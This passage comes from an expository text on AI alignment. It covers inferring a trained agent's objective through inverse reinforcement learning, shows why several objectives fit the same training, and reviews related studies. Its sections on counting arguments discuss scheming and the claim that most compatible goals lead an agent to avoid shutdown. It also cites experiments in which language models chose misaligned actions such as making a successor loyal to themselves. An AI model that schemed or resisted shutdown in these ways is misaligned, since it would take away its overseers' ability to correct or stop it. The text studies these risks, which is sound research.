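Developers can use the swap to test for the difference, or include it in training to penalise the difference. If they train the robot with every gripper in every building, a robot whose objective favours misses in the south building loses reward there whenever it waits with the 80% gripper. But they can do this only for surroundings they can reproduce. If the south building belongs to a customer and the robot first encounters it in deployment, training cannot penalise an objective that applies only there.

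## Estimating which compatible objective training will produce

More than one objective will fit the delivery robot's behavior in training, no matter how many environments the developers include, so an assessor has to estimate which one training most likely produced. IRL algorithms choose among compatible objectives using rules that their designers write down.

### Written rules and unwritten ones

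The *maximum-margin* rule, one of Ng and Russell's suggestions, picks the reward under which the demonstrator's policy beats the alternatives by the largest margin. Suppose every reward must lie between 0 and 2, and the algorithm maximises the sum of the gaps between the best and second-best actions at the shelf and the door. The inferred reward would be 2 each for reaching (with or without a parcel), entering the corridor and delivering, and 0 for waiting or dropping. A robot with this reward would enter the corridor even if the hatch had jammed.

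Maximum-entropy IRL starts with a list of features, such as parcels fetched and deliveries made. Many patterns of behaviour would match how often each feature occurred in the demonstrations. The algorithm picks the most random of these patterns and finds the feature weights that would produce it. If the list includes deliveries but not visits to the corridor, the algorithm can assign reward to deliveries but not to those visits.

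A *Bayesian* algorithm gives each reward a prior probability and multiplies it by the probability that an agent with that reward would behave as the demonstrator did. If the delivery reward starts out three times as probable as the corridor reward, and both predict every choice the robot makes equally well, the delivery reward is still three times as probable after a million episodes.

The assumptions behind these rules are explicit. In training, the choice of objective depends on the network's initial weights, its architecture, the order of the data and the optimiser, much as starting values can affect the result of a short run of Q-learning. Another run with a different random seed might produce a different objective, so it makes sense to think of training as a probability distribution over objectives. This distribution plays the same role as the prior in Bayesian inference, but the developers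 have to estimate it.

They could do so by repeating the training. Suppose they train 20 robots with different seeds, then jam the hatch, and all 20 drop the parcel at the door. They can then say with 95% confidence that fewer than 14% of such runs produce a robot that would enter the corridor. This bound is useful but not very reassuring, and even 20 runs would cost too much for a large model.

### What a known bias would change

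Skalse and Abate prove that no such rule can make a harmful ambiguity harmless. They also show that knowing the rule doesn't make IRL more tolerant of a wrong behavioural model, at least if the inferred reward has to be exactly equivalent to the true one.

If an approximate answer is good enough, a well-chosen rule can help a little. Let δ be the largest distance between two rewards that produce the same data. A badly chosen rule could be wrong by δ, while one that picks a reward in the middle of the class might never be wrong by more than δ/2. No rule can guarantee a smaller error, because it must return the same reward whichever of the two most distant candidates is true, and that reward can't be closer than δ/2 to both. When the dynamics or the discount rate changes, δ is about 1 on the STARC scale, where 1 is the maximum, so every rule is wrong by about 0.5 or more for some true reward.

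Assumptions about the true reward alone don't help much either, because every reward has the same ambiguity. But Skalse and Abate show that requiring both the true reward and the inferred one to come from a restricted set never increases the ambiguity and can remove it. For example, no ambiguity remains if the set contains only one reward.

This case fits a trained agent fairly well, because training selects the learned objective. If the developers knew that their method produced only objectives about completed deliveries, an assessor could ignore all the others, and the remaining candidates might all imply the same behavior when the hatch is jammed. Knowing the bias of the training method would therefore be very useful, even though knowing the bias of an IRL method is of little use.

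### Counting the goals that avoid shutdown

The simplest guess is that training isn't biased toward any of the compatible objectives. Krakovna and Kramar work out what this would imply for an agent that can be shut down. They call the set of compatible objectives the *training-compatible goal set*, and use rewards that depend only on the state. Their agent is in a state it never visited in training. One action shuts it down, which puts it in a terminal state. The others lead to other unfamiliar states, some of which are *recurrent*, meaning that the agent can keep returning to them.

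The argument swaps rewards between states:

1. Take a compatible goal under which shutting down is best. The agent collects the reward for the shutdown state once. It could instead have collected the reward for a recurrent state V times, where V counts repeated visits and discounts the later ones. If the discount rate is high enough, V is greater than 1, so the shutdown state must have the larger reward.
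2. Swap the two rewards. The recurrent state now has the larger reward, and the agent can collect it more than once, so avoiding shutdown is better.
3. The agent visited neither state in training, so the new goal fits its training behaviour as well as the old one did.
4. Do the same for each of the n recurrent states. Every swap puts the large reward in a different place, so each goal that accepts shutdown has n counterparts that avoid it.

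Excluding ties, such as a goal that rewards nothing, at least n/(n + 1) of the compatible goals therefore avoid shutdown, where n is the number of recurrent states. With nine recurrent states, that is at least 90%.

Suppose someone moves the delivery robot to a new building, where it can switch itself off or enter any of nine rooms and stay there permanently. At a discount rate of 0.9, staying in a room is worth 10 times the reward for a single visit, so V is 10 and the 90% bound applies. At a higher discount rate, more distant states count. At 0.9, a room the robot could first reach on its 23rd step has a V just below 1 and doesn't count.

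The bound can be far from the actual share. If the ten rewards are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, the robot switches itself off only when the reward for doing so is more than ten times the reward for each room, which happens for one goal in ten billion.

Krakovna and Kramar assume that the agent learns a goal, training picks it uniformly at random from the compatible set, the states and actions are finite, rewards are never negative, the discount rate is high, and the agent can't get from the new state to any state it visited in training. The assumption about negative rewards matters a great deal. If the ten rewards are uniform between −1 and 0 instead, the total penalty for staying in a room is ten times the penalty for a single visit, and the robot switches itself off for 65% of the goals. Many real training setups give a small penalty for every step.

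The assumption about unreachable states describes a drastic change, like a move to a building with no way back. It is meant to keep the swaps from changing rewards that training has already constrained, but it is slightly too weak to guarantee this. If the robot could have entered one of the new rooms during training and never did, a compatible goal has to make that room unattractive, so a swap that gives the room a large reward may no longer fit the robot's behaviour.

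The uniform draw is the most doubtful assumption. The proof also works under a weaker one, that training is equally likely to produce any two goals that differ only by such a swap. In effect, this assumes that what the agent learned about familiar states does not affect how it values unfamiliar ones. That is unlikely to be true of a neural network, which treats new inputs according to their resemblance to old ones. If one of the nine rooms looks like the parcel shelf, the robot's training probably affects how it values that room.

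### The dispute over counting

Belrose and Pope object to this whole style of reasoning in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (AI Optimists, 2024). They target Joe Carlsmith's argument about *scheming*, in which an AI system behaves well in training so that it can pursue other aims later. Carlsmith argues that a schemer could have almost any goal and still earn high reward, while a system that isn't scheming needs a fairly specific one. He concludes that schemers outnumber non-schemers among the systems that earn high reward, and that, other things being equal, we should expect training to produce a schemer.

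Belrose and Pope reply with a parallel argument that leads to a false conclusion. In an experiment they cite, a network learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. There are 100 million such problems, so a function that gets the examples right can still give any of 19,999 answers to each of the other 99,999,008. Almost all of these functions are useless at addition. If training picked one uniformly at random, the network would fail on new problems, but in practice such networks generalise. The argument also implies that larger networks should generalise worse, because they can represent more functions, but they usually generalise better.

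Networks can represent functions that fit the training data but generalize badly. Belrose and Pope show this with an experiment by Goldstein and colleagues, who deliberately trained image classifiers to do badly on data outside the training set. These networks were almost perfect on the training data and close to chance elsewhere. Many of them had weights close to those that ordinary training found, even though the ordinary network was right on 98.5% of the test data.

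The deeper objection is to the *principle of indifference*, under which we give every possibility the same probability when we have no reason to favour any. The resulting probabilities depend on how we describe the possibilities. The forum post *counting arguments in ai safety* illustrates this with Bertrand's paradox, which asks for the probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in it. The probability is 1/3 if we choose the chord's two endpoints at random, 1/2 if we choose its midpoint at random along a radius, and 1/4 if we choose its midpoint at random anywhere in the circle. The delivery robot example had the same problem, since the share of compatible rewards that sent the robot into the corridor varied from zero to 93% depending on the range we allowed.

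The best reply is that Belrose and Pope count functions when they should count settings of the network's weights. Training sets the weights, and many settings produce the same function. A simple function, like a straight line through some points, leaves much of the network free to vary, so far more settings may produce it than produce a function that memorises each point separately. Counting settings would then correctly predict that networks learn addition, but it could still favour schemers, or goals that lead an agent to avoid shutdown.

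This reply preserves the form of the argument but doesn't give a numerical estimate, because nobody knows how to count a network's settings by the objective they produce. It also can't support the n/(n + 1) result, which counts reward functions rather than settings. The swaps used to derive that result treat the rewards for unfamiliar states as interchangeable, much as the parody treats the answers to new addition problems.

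On the other hand, success at addition doesn't show that training finds the intended objective. The test problems were of the same kind as the examples, and the competing functions were mostly gibberish. In CoinRun, two simple objectives were compatible with training, and the agent generalised smoothly from the wrong one. Belrose and Pope would probably answer that the agent had no determinate goal, only behaviour that people describe as pursuing one. In their view, a designer should ask whether a system behaves well in the situations it is likely to meet. That may be the right question, but answering it still requires predicting the system's behaviour in situations that training left out.

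Part of the shutdown argument does not depend on counting. An agent can usually get more of whatever it values while it is still running, so many different goals give it some reason to avoid shutdown. How likely training is to produce one of these goals is an empirical question. The forum post makes a similar point with an example from biology: most sets of DNA that could produce an animal as clever as a mouse would produce one without legs, but natural selection produced many clever animals with legs.

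### Learning one task after another

*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) is the most systematic attempt to measure which objective training produces. Brown and Young trained agents to find an object in a small maze. Each object had a colour and a shape. An agent rewarded for reaching a red cross could have learned to seek crosses, red things or only red crosses, and all three would have earned the same reward.

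The agents received images of mazes with 8 × 8 squares. Reaching the goal gave a reward of 1, and every other step gave −0.1. The agents used a convolutional network, a standard design for images, with 4.8 million parameters. Each stage of training lasted 3 million steps and had one fixed goal. Goals came in three colours and four shapes, so there were 12 in all. Brown and Young trained one agent on each goal, then trained a copy of each agent on each of the eight red or black goals, which gave 108 agents. They call each sequence of stages a pipeline. Another 190 pipelines included a *distractor*, an object that gave no reward, which brought the total to 298 agents.

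In the test, each maze contained two objects, some with a colour or shape that the agent had never seen in training. Each agent played 100 episodes with each of the 276 pairs. Brown and Young recorded how often the agent reached each object first and how often it reached neither.

They first checked whether the agents had coherent preferences. For each agent, they gave every object a score and assumed that the chance of choosing one object over another depends only on the difference in their scores, as in the Boltzmann model. Scores fitted to three quarters of the pairs predicted the object the agent chose more often in 89.73% of the remaining pairs, excluding near-ties. Nothing in training rewarded this consistency, since the goal was always the same within a stage. The consistency is good evidence that a simple reward-like summary can describe how these agents behave in new situations,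 although it doesn't show that the networks compute anything like a reward.

Shape usually mattered more than colour. The agent trained on a red cross strongly preferred crosses to red objects, but an agent trained on a red diamond strongly preferred red objects and had only a weak preference for diamonds. Crosses had the strongest influence of any feature, and black, which was also the colour of the maze walls, had the weakest. Training did not distinguish colour from shape for either agent, and which one the network favoured depended on which features were easier to learn.

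Early goals also persisted. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then on a red cross still had a preference for blue objects and diamonds, although the second stage rewarded neither. When the two goals shared a feature, the second stage strengthened the preference for that feature, and the agent learned less about the new one. For example, when an agent trained on a red diamond was then trained on a red cross, the second stage mostly strengthened its preference for red, and its preference for crosses was much weaker than that of an agent trained only on the red cross. Animals show a similar effect, called *blocking*. Once a bell reliably predicts food, they learn little about a light that comes on with the bell.

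### A formula for what training leaves behind

Brown and Young explain these patterns with a model they call *latent policy gradients*. It replaces the network's millions of parameters with ten numbers, w, one for each colour or shape. An object with features φ has the value

$$v = \phi \cdot S w,$$

where φ is a list of ones and zeros and the matrix S sets how quickly the agent learns about each feature and how much it confuses one feature with another. If the object is alone in the maze, the agent reaches it with probability $p = e^v/(1+e^v)$.

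The model then simulates training as gradient ascent on p plus an entropy bonus with weight τ. The bonus stops v from growing forever, and the simulated training settles where v = 1/τ. If there is no distractor, every update changes w in the same direction, $S^\top\phi$. So if a stage begins with weights w₀ and runs to convergence, it ends with

$$w = w_0 + \frac{1/\tau - \phi \cdot S w_0}{\lVert S^\top \phi \rVert^2}\; S^\top \phi.$$

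The numerator is how far the goal's value falls short of its target. The rest of the formula divides that shortfall among the features. If there is a distractor, training also lowers the value of its features, and lowers it more if the agent often chooses the distractor.

Many settings of w give the goal its target value, and they form a flat surface. These settings represent the compatible objectives. The formula projects w from its value at the start of the stage onto that surface, so in this model training ends at the compatible objective that requires the smallest change in w.

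Suppose all features are equally easy to learn, the target value is 1 and every weight starts at zero. Training on a red cross has to raise its value from 0 to 1, so it adds 0.5 to red and 0.5 to cross. A red ring then already has a value of 0.5 because it is red. Training on it has to add only 0.5, split equally between red and ring.

| Training | Red | Cross | Ring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |
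| Red cross, then red ring | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Red ring, then red cross | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Both tasks, alternating until nothing changes | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.33 |

The agent that learned about crosses first and rings second prefers a blue cross to a blue ring. The agent that learned the same two tasks in the opposite order prefers the ring. A developer who knew only which rewards the agents had received couldn't tell which preference to expect. The model predicts that the difference would disappear if the developer kept alternating between the tasks.

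When the goals share no feature, as with a red cross and a blue ring, the formula gives the same result in either order. This matches the experiments, in which Brown and Young found strong effects of order only when the goals shared a feature.

We can also put the fitted values of S into the formula. Starting from zero, training on a red cross gives 67% of the resulting value to the shape and 33% to the colour. Training on a red diamond gives 44% to the shape and 56% to the colour. These splits match the preferences of the two agents that Brown and Young describe.

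To test the model, they compared its predictions with all the agents' choices, using an error measure on which uniform guessing scores 0.368. The full model scored 0.151. A version that used only the last stage of training scored 0.204, so earlier training matters. A version that included the tasks but not their order scored 0.153, almost as good as the full model. The order made more difference when they fitted the model only to agents with one stage of training and used it to predict the choices of agents with two. The error was then 0.185 for the full model and 0.202 for the version without order.

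The worked example suggests why order adds so little. Reversing the tasks changes the values of crosses and rings by 0.25 each, but leaving out a task removes one of those values. Many of the test pairs also differ in ways unrelated to order. A list of everything the agent was trained on is therefore more useful to an assessor than the exact sequence, though the sequence can still decide a close choice.

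Brown and Young acknowledge that their evidence is narrow. They used one kind of network, one algorithm and one kind of task, with at most two stages. They trained only one agent per pipeline, so we can't tell how much any single result depends on the random seed. They model an object's value as the sum of its features' values, which suits a world of coloured shapes but may not suit objectives such as honesty. The preference for shape over colour comes from the type of network, so other architectures would probably break the same ties differently.

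### Language models trained in stages

Developers first pretrain a language model to predict a huge amount of text, then fine-tune it on examples of good answers, and then train it on comparisons between better and worse answers or on other rewards. If early lessons persist here too, the reward used in the last stage is a poor guide to what the model pursues.

Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, tested this by varying the discussion of AI in models' pretraining data. They pretrained four language models with 6.9 billion parameters each, about a thousand times as many as the maze agents. One trained on ordinary web text, and another on the same text with most discussion of AI removed. The other two trained on ordinary text plus invented documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems in difficult situations behaved well (for one model) or badly (for the other).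 All four then went through identical fine-tuning and preference training.

Each scenario gave the models a choice between an aligned action and a misaligned one, such as making a successor loyal to its developers or to the model itself. Before fine-tuning, the model trained on ordinary text chose the misaligned action 45% of the time, and the one trained on text about well-behaved AI chose it 9% of the time. After fine-tuning, with an instruction to be helpful, harmless and honest, the figures were 34% and 9%. The same fine-tuning therefore produced very different models, depending on their earlier training.

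The model that had read about badly behaved AI, however, started out slightly worse than the ordinary model (51%) but was better after fine-tuning. A rule that early values persist would have predicted the wrong result. Tice and colleagues suggest that early exposure to bad behaviour may make that behaviour easier for later training to target. Adding the good documents only in the last 10% of pretraining still gave most of the benefit.

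Later stages of training also select among compatible objectives. In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) followed Llama 3 and Qwen 3 models through fine-tuning and preference training, repeatedly asking them 550 questions on contested topics such as immigration. Fine-tuning quickly set the models' positions, which depended on the dataset. A small Llama model became much more neutral on immigration when trained on real conversations with a chatbot, and more supportive when trained on a set of synthetic instructions. Standard preference training afterwards usually changed little.

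Bhatia and colleagues give an explanation close to the argument about compatible objectives. In the usual datasets, the preferred and rejected answers express nearly the same values, so they provide little signal for changing the model's values. When the researchers built a dataset in which the two answers took clearly different positions, preference training did change the models' values. Different algorithms also produced different values from the same data, so the choice of algorithm affected which of the compatible objectives the models learned.

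Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) also looked for alternative outcomes of a single training stage in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*. *Emergent misalignment* occurs when fine-tuning a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly on unrelated questions. They varied the learning schedule for one such task, looking for a run that learned the task equally well but stayed better aligned elsewhere, and found no strong example. But the model's internal activations on the test questions, recorded before fine-tuning, predicted how well aligned its answers to those questions would be afterwards.

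All three studies support the main lesson of the maze experiments, that earlier training affects how a model generalises from later training. None of them tests the projection formula, and they measure answers to questions, which may differ from what a model would pursue over a long task. For someone estimating what a particular language model learned, the results of Zhang and colleagues suggest that the model from before the last training stage provides better evidence than reruns of that stage with other settings. The support for this is still weak, because they varied the schedule for only one task, and failing to find an alternative doesn't show that none exists.

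## Inferring the objective from the finished agent

Besides reasoning about what training tends to produce, the developers can examine the finished robot. They can study it as an IRL observer studies a demonstrator, but unlike an observer of people, they can also rerun it in environments of their choice, read its weights and look up the reward used to train it.

### What each advantage removes

Rerunning the robot removes the most ambiguity. Placing it in the corridor shows what it does in a state it never visited, and changing the gripper rules out successor redistribution. Potential shaping is harder to rule out because doing so requires changing the discount rate, which nobody can simply reset in a trained network. But shaping seldom does harm as long as that rate stays the same.

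Reading the weights removes sampling error. With β = 50, the robot drops the parcel too rarely for anyone to observe, but its output layer still contains log-odds of 40 in favour of carrying on, and dividing by β gives the gap of 0.8. This works only if the robot is a Boltzmann agent. In a network trained by policy gradients without an entropy bonus, the log-odds grow for as long as training continues, so they partly measure how long the developers trained it.

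The weights may also include a critic. Its values could in principle rule out shaping, because the corridor is worth 2 under the training reward and 0 if the reward is given early. But the critic learned those values from the training reward, which the developers already know, and the CoinRun agent's policy did not follow its critic.

Knowing the training reward gives the developers a specific hypothesis to test about the agent's objective, but it doesn't rule out other objectives that fit the behaviour equally well. The training records also contain settings needed to model the agent's behaviour, such as the discount rate and the weight of any entropy bonus.

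### When the planner is unknown

All of this assumes a behavioural model. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what an observer can infer without one. They describe an agent by a reward function R and a *planner* p, any rule that turns a reward function into a policy. The observer sees only the policy π, and a pair (p, R) is compatible with π if p(R) = π.

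For every policy and every reward function, some planner connects the two. The proof takes one line: let the planner return π whatever the reward. So behaviour alone places no restriction at all on the reward. Here are three explanations of a robot that reaches and carries on:

| Planner | Reward | Why the robot carries on |
|---|---|---|
| Rational: picks the action with the highest value | Training reward | 1.8 is more than 1 |
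| Anti-rational: picks the action with the lowest value | Training reward with every sign reversed | −1.8 is less than −1 |
| Indifferent: returns this policy for any reward | Zero everywhere | It always does |

Observing the robot in more environments doesn't help identify its objective. If the hatch jams, the rational robot drops the parcel because a reward of 1 is more than 0, and the anti-rational robot, which minimizes reward, drops it because −1 is less than 0. The two behave identically in every environment, and an indifferent planner can also output whatever we see the robot do in each one.

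Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest explanation also fails. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest program that describes a planner and a reward. Applying the planner to the reward produces the policy, so a program for any compatible pair needs only a little extra code to become a program for the policy. No pair can therefore be much simpler than the policy. The indifferent pair needs only a little more code than the policy, so it is about as simple as a pair can be. A realistic account of a person's biases and values takes more code, and reversing all its signs adds almost none. The argument assumes a reasonable programming language, since a contrived one could make any chosen pair the shortest.

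The result is serious for people, because a machine that served the sign-reversed reward would do its owner great harm. The sign reversal matters less for a trained agent, because a robot that minimises a function makes the same choices as one that maximises its negative, and an assessor who wants to predict those choices can use either description.

Uncertainty about the planner matters if the planner might change. A robot that reaches at the shelf and drops the parcel at the door might have the training reward but look only one step ahead, so that it compares 1 for dropping with 0 for entering the corridor. Or it might plan fully but value a corridor delivery at 1 instead of 2, which makes carrying on worth 0.9. If the developers then give it enough computing time to plan two steps ahead, the first robot starts to carry on, while the second still drops the parcel. Predicting how an agent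 will behave when it becomes more capable therefore requires knowing which of its choices are mistakes.

In a post on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, Steinhardt and Evans simulated how assuming the wrong planner misleads IRL. Alice has nine days to finish a tedious task and puts it off until the last day. After six days, an algorithm that assumed she was optimal apart from random noise assigned a very high probability to her not caring about the task. An algorithm that allowed for *hyperbolic discounting*, a tendency to overweight the immediate future, never assigned this a high probability. They add that an observer can also be wrong about which actions are open to the agent or what it knows. If the robot's wheels can't turn into the corridor, dropping the parcel at the door is not evidence of its preferences.

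### Which errors a behavioural model tolerates

Skalse and Abate work out exactly which errors are harmless when the observer assumes one behavioural model and the agent follows another. The error is harmless if every reward that would produce the agent's policy under the assumed model is equivalent to the agent's true reward. "Equivalent" can mean having the same optimal policies or, more strictly, ranking all policies in the same order.

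| Assumed model | Error | Same optimal policies? | Same ranking? | Theorem |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann | Wrong β | Yes | Yes | 57 |
| Boltzmann | The agent follows another rule that takes every action sometimes and the best ones most often | Yes | No guarantee | 56 |
| Maximum entropy | Wrong α | Yes | Yes | 59 |
| Optimality | Any | No guarantee | No guarantee | 58 |
| All three | Wrong dynamics, however slightly | No guarantee | No guarantee | 62, 73 |
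| All three | Wrong discount rate, however slightly | No guarantee | No guarantee | 63, 74 |

A wrong β or α only rescales the inferred reward. Errors in the dynamics are more serious because they can make the inferred reward wrong in the environment where the observer uses it. If a gripper works 79% of the time and the observer assumes 80%, any such environment must differ from the real training environment or the assumed one. If it differs from the real one, some objectives that produce identical behaviour in training lead to different behaviour there, so no algorithm can be right about all of them. If it differs from the assumed one, the algorithm treats some objectives as interchangeable when they aren't, and may return the wrong one. The same reasoning applies to the discount rate. Theorems 73 and 74 also show that no bound below 0.5 on the STARC distance, whose maximum is 1, holds for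 every true reward.

As with the transfer theorems, the worst cases need extreme rewards. An observer who knew that a miss earns zero reward, but overestimated the gripper's success rate by one percentage point, would infer a reward of 0.9875 for a parcel instead of 1. The practical danger is a moderate error in a setting that nobody has checked. Skalse and Abate point out that researchers often choose discount rates somewhat arbitrarily, and that it can be hard to tell afterwards which rate produced a given policy.

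Developers can test their assumption about the discount rate by changing how long a reward takes to arrive. If they know that dropping the parcel gives 1 and that the only reward in the corridor is for delivery, the gap of 0.8 at the door fits either a robot that discounts at 0.9 and values a delivery at 2, or one that discounts at 0.6 and values it at 3. If they move the hatch so that a delivery takes three steps, then with β = 5 the first robot carries on 91% of the time and the second 15%.

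### Beliefs and goals trade off

The dynamics that matter in these theorems are the ones the agent believes in. If the robot's choices at the shelf show that it values reaching at 0.8, it may value a parcel at 1 and believe the gripper works 80% of the time, or value a parcel at 2 and believe the gripper works 40% of the time. We can calculate the parcel's value if we know the belief, and vice versa.

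IRL infers an agent's objective from its policy and a model of its environment. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) shows how to infer a model of the environment from the agent's policy and goals. The agent accepts goals as instructions, including sequences of up to n subgoals, and its chance of achieving each goal is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. The method offers the agent a choice between two incompatible goals. The agent probably pursues the one it can achieve more often, so its choice gives information about the environment.

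Suppose the robot took instructions like these, and the developers told it to get either at least eight parcels in ten reaches or at most seven. With an 80% gripper, a competent robot goes for at least eight. Offered at least nine or at most eight, it goes for at most eight. Those two choices alone place the gripper's success rate, as the robot's policy reflects it, between about 74% and 84%. In general, for a transition with true probability P, the estimate $\hat P$ satisfies

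$$|\hat P - P| \le \sqrt{\frac{2P(1-P)}{(n-1)(1-\delta)}}.$$

The error is at most 0.06 when P = 0.8, the goals have depth 101 and the failure rate is 10%. The estimate can still miss rare events such as a jam, because a small absolute error can be many times their probability. Richens and colleagues also prove that one can infer nothing about the dynamics from an agent that is competent only at goals it can achieve with its next action, even if the agent is optimal.

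The proof requires that the agent pursue the goals it receives. If a robot had learned to treat "parcel" as "miss", its answers to the same questions would imply a gripper that works 20% of the time. Each method assumes what the other infers, so running both on the same behaviour doesn't determine beliefs and goals together.

### What behaviour alone can predict

An assessor may be able to predict a decision without separating the two. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* considers an agent that maximises its expected utility, a number between 0 and 1, according to its own model of the world. The assessor sees what follows each decision in training, including the utility. The agent is *grounded*, meaning its beliefs about these consequences are correct. It is *weakly predictable* after a change if the assessor can rule out at least one decision, whichever world model the agent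 has.

Suppose the change fixes some variable Z at the value z, and the outcome Y is either 1 (good) or 0 (bad). The agent's preference for decision d over decision d\* is then at least

$$P_d(z, Y{=}1) + P_{d^*}(z, Y{=}0) - 1.$$

When Z had the value z anyway, the change makes no difference, so the training data still apply. In all other cases, the agent might believe that d would fail and d\* would succeed. The observer can rule out d\* only if this number is positive.

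The paper's example is an AI system that chooses between two treatments. In training, 40% of patients had a certain blood pressure. Treatment 1 worked for all of these patients and treatment 0 for half of them. A second drug then gives every patient that blood pressure. The system might still prefer treatment 0, even though treatment 1 seems the obvious choice, because the bound is 0.4 + 0.2 − 1 = −0.4. The bound in the other direction is −0.8, so the observer can't rule out either treatment.

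If the decision doesn't affect Z, the bound can be positive only when z occurred in more than half of the training cases. The robot's hatch never jammed in training, so its training behaviour doesn't rule out anything about a jam. Evidence from several environments tightens the bounds. If the agent learns that something has changed but not how, the observer can never rule out any decision.

These results assume that the agent's objective is the utility the observer measures. The paper relaxes this assumption for a medical system that has learned its own concept of health. If that concept agrees with the official measure in at least 90% of the cases that are healthy by that measure, the bounds fall to −0.64 and −0.82. If nothing links the two, both bounds fall to −1, the lowest possible value. Anyone assessing a trained agent therefore needs some assumption about how the learned objective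 relates to the training reward to make even a weak prediction.

### Rewards recovered from language models

Researchers have applied IRL to small language models trained to avoid toxic text. They usually treat a whole answer as a single action, so there are no dynamics to model incorrectly.

In *Insights from the Inverse*, Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues (2024) trained two Pythia models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, using RL on a reward from a toxicity classifier. They then tried to recover that reward by maximum-margin IRL, fitting a linear score on top of a frozen model's internal representation so that non-toxic text scored higher than toxic text. On 500 held-out sentences, half of them toxic, the recovered rewards separated toxic from non-toxic sentences with 84% accuracy for the smaller model and 89% for the larger.

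Both scores were slightly better than the original reward model's. If a recovered reward agrees with human labels more often than the training reward does, it can't be the same function. The recovery procedure used examples sorted into toxic and non-toxic, so it could have produced a good toxicity detector whatever the language model had learned. This is more worrying for the larger model, because RL had hardly changed it. Its probability of producing toxic text on a standard set of prompts fell only from 23.7% to 22.2%.

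The experiment also shows partial identifiability directly. The researchers saved a reward model after each of 60 rounds of fitting. Eight of those for the smaller model performed about equally well, with F1 scores (which combine precision and recall) above 0.80. Some of the eight mainly penalised toxic text, while others mainly rewarded non-toxic text. Joselowitz and colleagues regard this variety as a strength because a developer can choose the reward that suits a new task, but the choice would be arbitrary in an audit of the model's objective.

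Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Failures*, tried to reduce the ambiguity by concentrating on pairs of answers that the recovered reward ranks wrongly or scores almost equally. They trained four models with 135 million to 410 million parameters against a toxicity classifier, then collected 20,000 pairs for each, with one answer from before training and one from after. Their method adds a correction to the reward for the difficult pairs and demands a clearer preference there. They measured how well each recovered reward classified text, using F1 and AUC (the chance that a random non-toxic text outscores a random toxic one). They also measured its distance from the classifier's reward with a version of STARC, on which lower is better. These are the results for the 410-million-parameter Pythia model with maximum-entropy IRL:

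| Method | F1 | AUC | Distance from training reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.760 | 0.885 | 0.709 |
| Failure-aware, using toxicity labels to find failures | 0.757 | 0.909 | 0.628 |
| Failure-aware, using only the reward's own uncertainty | 0.802 | 0.922 | 0.822 |

The version that predicted best was the furthest of the three from the training reward. According to the paper's text, that version had the lowest distance, but in its table the version with labels does. Patel and colleagues also prove that the extra constraints shrink the set of rewards that fit, but the analyst chooses how large a gap in reward to require between two answers. If the true reward scores them almost equally, requiring a large gap excludes it.

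Rewards recovered in this way are useful for training. A model of 360 million parameters retrained on a failure-aware reward produced toxic text about 6% of the time, compared with 9% for standard IRL and 4% for the original reward. But predicting or reproducing a model's outputs is a much weaker achievement than identifying its objective. Developers usually train language models with a penalty for moving away from the original model π₀. If that penalty has weight α and training converges, the reward for answer o to prompt p satisfies

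$$r(p,o) = \alpha \log\frac{\pi(o \mid p)}{\pi_0(o \mid p)} + v(p),$$

where v(p) can be any number for each prompt. Anyone with both sets of weights can calculate the right-hand side. Like the log-probability reward for a maximum-entropy robot, it fits perfectly whatever the model learned, so the fit is no evidence about a goal.

High accuracy is also weak evidence that a recovered reward matches the agent's objective. Steinhardt and Evans imagine someone who spends 99 days on boring work to achieve something important on day 100. The theory that this person enjoys boring work predicts 99% of the days correctly. A theory with the right goal but a few small errors about how the work serves it could easily score worse. A recovered reward becomes evidence about an objective when it correctly predicts behaviour in a new situation where rival objectives predict something else. Classification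 scores on more text of the same kind don't test that.

### Looking inside as well

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, compared an agent's behaviour with evidence from its internals. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, a text map of a grid with walls and asked it to reach a goal square one move at a time. Its moves became less accurate as grids grew larger and more maze-like. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start with the goal, made no significant difference, which suggests that the model was responding to the task rather than to incidental features of the layout.

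A useless key did affect the model's moves. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key and reached the goal every time. With the door removed, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves took it closer to the key. In another grid with two equally short routes, it picked up a key lying on one of them in 67% of runs. An IRL observer could explain this with a small reward for keys. The cause might instead be a belief that the key would be needed, or a habit from other texts and games in which keys matter.

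To find out how the model represented the grid, the researchers trained *probes*, small classifiers that predict facts about the grid from the network's internal activity. The probes recovered a coarse map, with the approximate positions of the agent and the goal, as well as plans several moves long. The model's moves were broadly consistent with this map. A move that looks like a mistake on the real grid may therefore be reasonable given the map, and an observer who can decode the map is less likely to mistake an error in it for an unusual goal.

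Probes show that information is present in the network, but this doesn't prove that the network uses it to choose. In this study, the prompt also stated the goal, so the probes could confirm that the model represented its task, but they weren't designed to discover an unspecified objective.

### Objectives across every possible environment

If a finite set of tests is consistent with several objectives, we might define an agent's objective by its behaviour across an infinite set. The Alignment Forum post *Re-Define Intent Alignment?* proposed judging a system's intentions by its mesa-objective, the criterion it uses internally, rather than by its behavioural objective. In the discussion that followed, one commenter suggested that the mesa-objective is whatever the agent is revealed to be pursuing across every environment that physics allows, while the behavioural objective is whatever fits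 a limited set of tests. On this view, an agent that does badly at X in a new environment may not have lost any competence, because X may never have been its objective.

Another participant objected that nobody can remove an agent from the world and place it in arbitrary environments, because the observer draws the line between agent and environment. The commenter accepted that the line is arbitrary but thought it was a useful fiction and necessary for any definition of an agent's objective.

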